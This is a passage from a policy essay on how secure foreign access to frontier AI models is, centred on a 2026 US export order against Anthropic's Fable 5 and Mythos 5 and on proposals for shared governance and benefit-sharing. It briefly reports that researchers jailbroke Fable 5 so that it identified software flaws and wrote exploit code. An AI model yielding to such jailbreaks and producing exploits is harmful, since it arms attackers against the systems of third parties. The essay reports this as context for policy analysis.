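| From 1 July | The public worldwide | American organisations already approved; Anthropic was still negotiating access for others |

Sources disagree about whether the government kept its restrictions on Mythos 5. A Business Standard column of 10 July says it lifted them only for Fable 5. But Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that Lutnick's letter of 30 June withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) agrees. The column was right that most people still couldn't use Mythos 5, but this was because Anthropic had never released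 it to the public. The legal ban on supplying foreign partners had ended, but Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about when they could have the model.

### The reported danger

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or prompt it so that its safeguards fail. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick mentioned in his letter a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials also worried about a Glasswing partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

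Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is correct, the order kept very little from a Chinese intelligence officer, who could have used Kimi.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. CEPA, a think tank, says the United States and Britain both reviewed the model before its release. These accounts could all be true if officials changed their minds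 when they saw Amazon's findings.

There is a reasonable case for acting first and checking afterwards, because an official who hears that Fable's safeguards have failed can't know at first how badly. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that somebody will probably find a way round all of Fable's safeguards eventually. These risks would justify pausing the model for everyone, but they don't explain an order that, on paper, let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 and stopped an Australian intelligence agency from using it.

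Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that also refuses harmless programming requests more often than before. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. In return, Lutnick lifted the controls but reserved the right to bring them back "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign customers' access now depends partly on how well Anthropic keeps its promises to the American government, and those customers have no say in judging that.

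### The law and the contracts

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, Lutnick cited two powers. The first is a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

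It is doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. When a doctor in Sydney asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer leaves them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology, and export rules mostly deal with possession. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules apply only when there is a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release.

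The department could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard essay compares this with finished software, from which a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the original code. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts finished software despite this, so the distillation argument looks weak. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favourable to the government and considers its legal authority plausible. He has raised the theory that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to make a controlled item.

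The company Legion Legaltech sued the US government on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never rule on its claims. Even a very strong lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the cut-off lasted. A foreign government that relies on American courts to protect its access needs to be able to manage without the model until they rule.

Contracts gave customers even less protection. A study of AI companies' standard terms by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, cited in Solicitors Journal (2026), found that many providers may suspend a service where the law requires it, and some may change their list of supported countries during the contract. The terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the provider's control, so the provider no longer has to supply the service, though the customer usually still has to pay. Large customers can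 negotiate better terms, such as notice, a lower fee or the right to leave without penalty. These terms would reduce the loss, but no private contract can oblige a company to break its own country's law.

Some users may not have known that they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that their sales or programming tools might send requests to the model automatically. An office in Nairobi could therefore have lost a feature of its accounting software without ever dealing with Anthropic.

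### Australia, Europe and the Emirates

Australia's national security agencies and the organisations that defend its critical infrastructure had received access to Mythos two weeks before the order, and the Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that the order took it away. But they may have kept the version they had, Mythos Preview, because the directive named only the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. They could no longer count on access to Mythos 5. Prins Ralston, the society's interim head, expected Australia to go on using foreign AI but wanted it to build more skills and capability at home.

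In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. They did lose it, but they had had access for only three days, so it is unlikely that any hospital depended on it yet. Most could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which cost half as much and which they had presumably been using the week before.

Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the US order removed that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off another wake-up call for Europe. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. The German MEP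 Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

The EU already had a plan to reduce its dependence. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes proposals that the Commission published on 3 June, nine days before the order. They aim to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, as part of an estimated €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud computing and AI over a decade. The Commission hasn't confirmed where the money will come from. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to any supplier, so the proposals would probably not have protected most European users even if they had been in force.

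European officials then asked for the model back. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2 July 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing and said that the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He also insisted that European legislation was not up for negotiation. A week earlier, while the United States was still withholding the models, the EU and several European governments had signed Pax Silica, the American declaration on supply chains.

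The United Arab Emirates asked for a role in the decision. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process so that they could apply similar controls themselves instead of having them imposed. This seems a sensible priority for a country that hosts American AI infrastructure. The directive depended on the user's nationality, so an Emirati engineer could not have avoided it by using a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

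Axios concludes that the White House now judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race, and that even close partners can expect to be trusted only in some cases. At the G7 summit in June, governments had discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Such a scheme might suit France or Japan, but Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. Most potential recipients of benefit-sharing would be in the second group.

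Some Americans think the cut-off will erode foreign trust in the United States. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might decide not to build on American AI. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) compares the cut-off to events in 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The Obama administration made real reforms, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry may prove right over ten years, but the damage to the United States was small in the first three weeks, because Europeans who were angry about the cut-off still wanted the best model and had nowhere else to get it.

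### How much can one short cut-off show?

The episode showed most clearly how quickly access can end. On the day it received the letter, Anthropic shut down a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said publicly that it thought the order was a mistake, but it obeyed, so a promise of access from Anthropic alone would not have protected anyone.

Americans lost the models in the shutdown too, so the order in which access returned is better evidence of whether the United States puts foreigners last. Mythos 5 went first to American institutions, and the defenders of Australian power grids or European banks were still waiting after the controls ended. The government may have had security reasons for this, but an ally with an urgent need would still have had to wait.

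The cut-off may also have been shorter because it affected Americans. American companies lost a tool they wanted, and many security experts at American firms told the government so. By 26 June the government had found a way to avoid this problem by approving a list of organisations and leaving everyone else out. If it starts with such a list next time, or if companies learn to check nationality, mostly foreigners will lose access, and they can't vote in American elections. A future cut-off could then last much longer than nineteen days.

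*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right about the motive. Lutnick demanded nothing from any foreign government, so the order wasn't coercion. But a recipient state also has to care about what the leading state can do, and if the United States can cut off Europe by accident while dealing with a jailbreak, it can presumably do so deliberately.

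The order might also have been related to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". That would make the case a poor guide to how the government treats other companies, except that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners in late June, at the government's request and without any published order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. The dispute may explain why Anthropic received a legal order, but not why the government wanted control over who could use the newest models.

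No second order against a named model appears to have become public since then. This is only weakly reassuring, because these letters are confidential and the public learned of the first one from Anthropic. The United States has not announced any treaty that would prevent another order.

The episode can't show what a long cut-off would do to a country that has relied on a model for years, because Fable 5 was new, older models still worked, and the clerks it might replace were still in their jobs. The episode also can't show whether the United States would have kept a formal access commitment, since it hadn't made one. A treaty might have forced officials to consult allies first or to exempt allied cyber-defenders, but a national security exception would have let Lutnick send much the same letter.

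A recipient state should therefore be careful about concluding from the June cutoff that it needs a treaty. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, if a country raises its estimate of its market risk from 10% to 30% because of the cutoff, the confidence it needs in the promise falls from 91% to 73%. But the government making the promise would be the same one that cut off the market. If the country thinks the promise is also 30% likely to fail, its confidence is only 70%, and it should still decline. The cutoff strengthens the case for an agreement only if the agreement would make a letter like Lutnick's harder to send.

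### Would Chinese models be safer?

Some countries might respond by switching to Chinese models, but in early July news broke that China was considering limits too. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that over the previous month the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on the most capable models, both closed and open-weight, with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) adds that the talks also covered unreleased models and penalties for leaking or stealing the technology. *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (OECD, 2026), a later entry in an incident database, also mentions possible controls on chip technology and important training data.

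The timing suggests retaliation, since some of these meetings must have taken place while the American ban was in force, but the idea predates the ban. According to Business Standard, Chinese legal scholars had met a few months earlier to plan a law that might let Beijing keep frontier systems for domestic use or withhold them from the public. The columnist thinks China may have real security concerns, because it would be giving up a useful way to extend its economic power through cheap models.

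China was reportedly still weighing the restrictions in mid-September, when Xi offered the BRICS countries an open-source AI community. It appears not to have announced a decision since. It could do both by publishing good models for its partners and keeping the best ones at home.

A Chinese ban would also work differently from the American one, because it couldn't switch off open-weight models that foreign users had already downloaded. A ministry in Jakarta running such a model on its own machines, for example, would lose only later versions.

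## What changes when companies hold the capability?

A government can stop a company from serving foreigners by sending it one letter, as the June order showed. An access commitment may require the government that signed the treaty to make a company supply a model it would rather keep to itself or charge more for, which is much harder.

### Who promises and who controls

A treaty signed by the United States binds the United States, not Anthropic or OpenAI. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty doesn't automatically become law that American courts can enforce. Congress would therefore probably have to pass a statute before a court could order a company to serve country R. Without that statute, R could accuse the United States of breaking the treaty but would have no claim against the company.

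The government could also buy access in bulk and pass it on, which needs only a budget, or make federal contracts conditional on serving treaty partners. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill certain orders first, and it covers some help for foreign critical infrastructure. That might protect R's power grid in an emergency, but it would be a stretch to use the act to provide half-price chatbot access for ten years.

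A government may also be reluctant to use these powers. An opinion column in Daily Sabah describes a mutual dependence in which the state needs a few companies for intelligence and cyber-defence, and the companies need its contracts, security clearances and protection from foreign competitors. A government already bargaining with a company over military uses of its models is unlikely to use much of its influence on R's subscription price.

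Since a company's promise doesn't bind its government, R needs the company to promise supply and the government to promise not to block it. If R thinks each is 85% likely to keep its word, and the risks are independent, R is about 72% confident of keeping access. If a cloud company also has to cooperate and is equally reliable, R's confidence falls to 61%, below the 64% that a country with a 40% market risk needed in the earlier comparison.

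### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic already runs something like an access scheme without a treaty. When it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose the first users itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

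On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, making it more international. They included providers of power, water and health care, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. ENISA may not have used it much, since the European Commission was still discussing joining a month later.

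Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is a sensible way to prevent the most damage when places are limited, but it works against small countries. Fewer than twenty countries have 100 million inhabitants, so an attack on a typical country's tax system could not affect that many people.

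A country can still benefit without access. In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mythos Preview also found a way to take complete control of machines running Linux, the system on most of the world's servers, and the maintainers have fixed those flaws. A ministry in R that runs Linux can get the fixes free by installing an update. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offered another $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software. But nobody in the programme is likely to check software that only R uses.

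In October 2026 Anthropic moved to a system of applications with published criteria, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Permitted work | Main conditions | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking for flaws | Verified identity and basic security controls | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations only; background checks and proof of expertise; up to 75 users | Two weeks |
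| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only; stricter security; up to 25 users | None |

Glasswing members move to the top tier. Government teams can apply for Red Team Access, and R's ministry can now at least see what evidence it would need. Some of that evidence will be easier to produce in rich countries. For example, a private testing firm can qualify by being a full member of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international body that includes teams from very few low-income countries.

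Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government". A foreign company that tests power grids therefore needs a review involving American officials even when no export order is in force. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Because the supplier judges its own case, this is a bad sign under the earlier test of neutral dispute settlement.

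Anthropic was more open than the US government to letting foreigners use a model that can break into banks. Its June list of permitted users covered more than 15 countries, while the list that Lutnick approved later that month was entirely American. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. For now, a country's chance of getting the best cyber-defence depends on rules that a foreign company can change.

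A country that one company turns down can't count on getting access from another, because other companies have also restricted their strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power in the industry, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

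### A pledge of future profits

Companies could also promise money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) asks them to do so in a binding contract and suggests how to set the payments. The rate rises in steps, as with income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. This table applies the paper's illustrative schedule to a company whose annual profit, before income tax, is 2% of world output. Bursa's *Advanced and large emerging economies to dominate world economy rankings in 2026* (2026) puts world output at $123.6 trillion, based on IMF forecasts, so the company would earn about $2.5 trillion.

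| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Payment as a share of world output | Payment in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% | $11 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% | $247 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.209% | $258 billion |

The company would give away a little over 10% of its profit, which matches the report's own calculation. The payment would be larger than the foreign aid that all rich donor countries together gave in 2023. But the amount raised depends heavily on how concentrated profits are. If ten companies each made a profit equal to 0.2% of world output, their combined profit would be the same, but each would owe only 1% of the part above 0.1%, and together they would pay about $12 billion. The Clause would therefore raise the most money when a single company dominated, which is also when recipients would have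 the fewest other suppliers.

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no company was profitable enough to owe anything. This can't have been quite right, because a page earlier they had put Saudi Aramco in the 1% bracket. It is no longer right for chip companies either. At current world output, payments start at a profit of about $124 billion. NVIDIA earned about $195 billion in operating income in the nine months to 25 October 2026. Its net income was about $183 billion, also well above the threshold.

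If Nvidia's fourth quarter matches its third, it would owe about $1.5 billion for the year. Shared among 2 billion people, that is 75 cents each. It would owe this only if it had signed, and it isn't clear that a company earning its money from chips rather than AI systems would be asked to. Google and Microsoft may also be over the threshold, though mostly because of advertising, software and cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably owe nothing, since even their revenue for the year is unlikely to reach $124 billion.

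A company might sign because the pledge looks cheap in advance. In an earlier paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. They put the present cost of its pledge at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The pledge is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay it. If the chance of a windfall rose to 10%, the pledge would cost ten times as much, and the company would have more reason to refuse. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also supports signing early, because in its model a well-chosen clause can often make every company safer and better off in expectation as long as none has a clear lead.

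No frontier developer appears to have signed. Even if one did, its contract would be with the body that distributes the money, so that body could sue for payment and R could not. R's share would depend on rules that nobody has yet written. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the money should go equally to every state, to each person or mainly to the poor. They want the pledge to cover the whole group's consolidated accounts because a company might otherwise try to move profits into affiliates that hadn't signed.

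### OpenAI's charter and its restructuring

Dennis and colleagues point out that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Because the charter is not a contract, nobody outside the company could sue for a share. The company's old cap on investors' returns gave the principle some financial effect, since the non-profit would get any returns above the cap. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment.

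OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if their value rises enough. It kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and making society more resilient to AI.

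Whether this leaves more for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the caps would have limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI distributes $1 trillion, the Foundation gets nothing under the old rules and $260 billion with a fixed 26% stake. If it distributes $5 trillion, the Foundation gets $4 trillion under the old rules and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The new arrangement is better for the Foundation up to about $1.35 trillion and worse beyond that. The restructuring therefore costs the Foundation most in the extreme case the cap was meant for, though the right to extra shares might make up some of the difference.

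Some of OpenAI's promises became easier to enforce. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments on safety and on the Foundation's control before allowing the restructuring, and they can sue OpenAI if it breaks them. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation, or a smaller stake if it is listed on a stock exchange, can sue if its directors ignore the public purpose. The Foundation can also replace OpenAI's directors.

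No foreign government or person abroad holds any of these rights. The attorneys general answer to voters in two American states, and the Foundation's board decides how to spend its money. The board could spend all $25 billion in the United States without breaking a promise to R.

### Who gets to tax the profits

The simplest objection to voluntary pledges is that governments should tax the profits and spend the money democratically. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. But a tax mainly benefits the citizens of the state that collects it. If the United States taxed OpenAI heavily, it would have no obligation to send any of the money to Kenya. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that taxes may be insufficient if a few companies monopolise the windfall, and treats the Windfall Clause as a middle way.

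Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office. A company that serves R from machines in Virginia has no such base there. Building a data centre in R might create one, but R could usually tax only the modest profit from running the building. The larger profit from owning the model would go wherever the company holds its intellectual property, often the United States or a low-tax country such as Ireland.

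In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories backed a plan to make the largest multinationals pay some tax where their customers are. It would cover companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and reallocate a quarter of their profit above a 10% margin. The plan can't take effect without American ratification, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. The other half of the plan, a 15% minimum tax, has gone further, but in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from its main cross-border rules.

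This example compares the amounts R could collect. A million people in R pay $20 a month for an American AI service, so the company's revenue there is $240 million a year. At a 30% profit margin, its profit is $72 million.

| Rule | What R can tax | R's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty, no fixed base in R | Nothing | 0 |
| The 2021 plan, with R's tax rate at 25% | $12 million of profit | $3 million |
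| A 3% levy on sales | $240 million of sales | $7.2 million |
| A 16% value-added tax | $240 million of sales | $38.4 million |

The United States could collect about $15 million on the same profit at its standard federal rate of 21%. Value-added tax would raise the most for R, but R's own customers would probably pay most of it, so it would do little to share the company's gains. A levy on the company's sales would come closer to doing that, though the company might still pass some of the cost on to its customers. Kenya charges foreign digital companies a levy that works out at about 3% of sales.

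Such levies also expose R to pressure from the leading state. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Most recipient states would find it harder than Canada to resist. The United Nations is negotiating a tax convention, with a separate protocol on cross-border services, and aims to finish in 2027. The United States left the talks in February 2025, so the agreements may not bind the country where most of the profits are. R could also buy shares in AI companies, which would give it part of the profit whatever the tax rules are.

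### Several companies or one public project?

Recipients might prefer several competing companies to a single government-run project. If one company raises its price or drops R as a customer, R can go to another. Companies also lose money when their government stops exports, so they have a reason to resist, as Anthropic publicly did. In a government-run project, the government that wants R's vote at the United Nations would also control the model. A company's decision to withhold a model may not matter for long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

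But American competitors still answer to the same government and rely on TSMC for nearly all their chips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each company has a 10% chance over ten years of dropping R for its own reasons, and that there is a 20% chance the American government forbids all of them to serve R.

| R's suppliers | Chance that R loses access to all of them |
|---|---|
| One American company | 28% |
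| Two American companies | 20.8% |
| Five American companies | 20.0% |
| Two American companies and one Chinese company with its own separate 28% risk | 5.8% |
| Two American companies, and a treaty that halves the risk of a government ban | 10.9% |
| One American public project, no treaty | 20% |
| One American public project, and the same treaty | 10% |

Adding a second American supplier reduces R's risk, but adding three more does almost nothing, because the remaining risk comes from the US government, which all of them are subject to. Adding a Chinese supplier reduces the risk of losing access altogether the most, though R might then have to manage with weaker models.

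In this example a public project is about as safe for R as two companies, but only because the table uses the same probability of a government cutoff for both. The government might be more likely to cut R off if it owned the model, since no company would lose revenue or complain. If that raised the risk from 20% to 30%, R would be safer with the two companies. But a treaty could bind a public project directly, without a new law to compel a private owner, and could give other countries a say in running it. A country worried about prices or commercial refusals should prefer competing companies. A country more worried about the American government gains little from a third or fourth American supplier, and should focus on restraining that government or finding a supplier outside its control.

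## Which arrangements make access harder to withdraw?

A country that doesn't want its access to depend on a supplier's goodwill could hold votes in the organisation that builds the model, own shares in the company, or keep a copy of the model on its own machines. Four questions help compare these options: who can stop the service, what the recipient keeps if it stops, what say the recipient has, and what danger wider access adds. An ordinary contract with an American company does badly on the first three, because several parties can stop the service, the recipient would keep only its own records, and it has no vote. It does well on the fourth, because the company can watch for misuse and close an abuser's account.

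### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out an unusually concrete plan for shared control, including a draft treaty. He calls it an "Intelsat for AGI", after an international satellite organisation. Nine countries would found a joint project to build artificial general intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build it, and members would stop training frontier models outside the project without permission. MacAskill calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries a meaningful role.

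Votes would depend on ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go free to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries' shares would carry votes.

Suppose first that all the shares outside the United States carry votes, so that the others have 48%.

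| Type of decision | Can the United States pass it alone? | Can the 48% block it? | Can the 48% pass it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, which seems to include the price of access | Yes | No | No |
| Major, such as deploying a model, setting its basic aims, publishing its weights or amending the treaty | No, it needs two-thirds of the votes | Yes, if holders of more than a third of all votes refuse | No |

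Blocking a major decision takes about seven-tenths of the minority's votes. To pass one, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, and the other founders' 15 are just enough. The plan's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, four of the eight smaller ones could then block a major decision, even though they would hold only 7.5% of the votes if the eight had equal shares. The draft treaty omits this requirement, which would remove much of the smaller founders' protection.

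The 48% could also be much smaller in practice. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only shares with votes counted towards the total, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to pass major decisions alone. The same might happen early on, before anyone has bought those shares. A treaty could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes, or by also requiring the founders' agreement.

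Even a solid blocking minority can't make the project do anything. If the United States doesn't want to deploy a new model, the other members can't outvote it. Their votes protect them much better against bad changes, such as a model loyal to one government, than against being denied access to the next model.

Country R would probably not be a member. If it were in good standing, it could buy restricted API access, receive a share of the profit and have the members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. If R had 30 million people, it would get about $450 million, or $15 per person, from a hypothetical annual profit of $1 trillion. A country of one million would get about $270 per person, because half of the 10% is split equally among countries and only half by population. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. A seat on the board also requires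 more than 1% of the investment, and even India's free share would be only about 0.9% if every country were in good standing.

The vote on R's standing matters most to R, and the draft treaty treats it as a major decision. If R keeps its standing until two-thirds of the votes are cast to end it, the United States can't exclude R on its own as long as it holds only 52% of the votes. If R needs two-thirds of the votes to renew its standing, the United States can exclude R on its own by voting no.

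MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project once AGI has been built. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. This would make a takeover harder, but the data centres must be able to run the model, and a government that controls half of them may find a way to keep using it. The threat of a shutdown might deter the United States from excluding R. If the United States excluded R anyway, Germany could shut down data centres in protest, but this wouldn't restore R's access.

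The treaty would be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The commitment problem could make this a bad time for the weaker members to negotiate, since the United States might need them less than ever by then.

### What happened to the original Intelsat

The United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. It chose a shared system largely to win support in developing countries during the Cold War. But it kept those countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to ask for one vote per country.

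Votes depended on how much each member used the system, which at first gave the United States 60.1%. A limit on new members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen types of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the United States' share, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't stop it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

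The United States had secured a quick agreement on favourable terms by promising to negotiate a permanent one later, and it kept that promise. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management from an American company, COMSAT, to Intelsat itself. This is encouraging because a leading state gave up a majority it already had. But everyone had expected its technological lead to shrink, so the concession would probably have become harder to avoid. If the United States expected its lead in AI to grow, it might not agree to the same terms.

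Intelsat served poorer countries well for a long time. Members could own their ground stations and had free access to its inventions and technical data. When competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, its rules against price discrimination lowered prices for developing countries too. But rich members gradually lost interest as regional satellites and fibre-optic cables gave them alternatives, and the end of the Cold War weakened the American motive to support it. They privatised Intelsat in 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to oversee the new company's public service duties, including its service to countries that depended on it. An AI agreement would need a similar plan for maintaining access when its sponsors leave.

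Allies can ask for more from the United States over AI than they could over Intelsat, because it depends on them for chips and chip-making machines but had little need of their satellite technology. But AI also has greater military importance. Armed forces could set up their own satellite systems and leave Intelsat to civilians, while one general-purpose AI model may be useful to both.

### Owning part of the company

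In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests keeping AI in private companies and letting people and governments all over the world, including America's rivals, buy shares in those that develop AGI. A single country might own up to 20%, for example. Companies could give some shares more votes and reserve these for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

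Shares would give R money to spend on another supplier if it lost access to the company's models. Suppose R invests $1 billion and its shares triple in value before the American government stops the company from serving it. R could then sell the shares for $3 billion. But it could not use them to demand service. Bostrom accepts that the host government may restrict sales of AI abroad for security reasons, and R would then own part of a system it couldn't use.

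R's shares are also only as safe as the host government allows. The United States could nationalise the company, tax its profits heavily or force foreigners to sell. It already reviews foreign investments for security risks and can limit investors' voting rights and access to information. Bostrom lists several ways to make expropriation harder. Treaties could protect foreign shareholders, and holding companies abroad could own some of the intellectual property. The company could also put data centres and model weights in other countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its commitments.

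Another of his proposals is for several countries to share the power to halt the company's American data centres. Each country would regularly send a message signed with its own cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only if they received enough messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the centres would stop only if at least six countries refused to send one. R would therefore have to persuade five others that its complaint was worth the disruption. It might persuade them if the United States seized everyone's shares, but probably not if it seized only R's.

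Bostrom also relies on self-interest. If influential Americans own the same shares as foreigners, they have a reason to oppose nationalisation. But they have much less reason to oppose a measure that affects only foreigners, and might even profit if it let them buy R's shares cheaply. Western governments have singled out a foreign owner before, freezing about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Most recipient states will never start such a war, but even a state's own money may be out of reach in a serious conflict.

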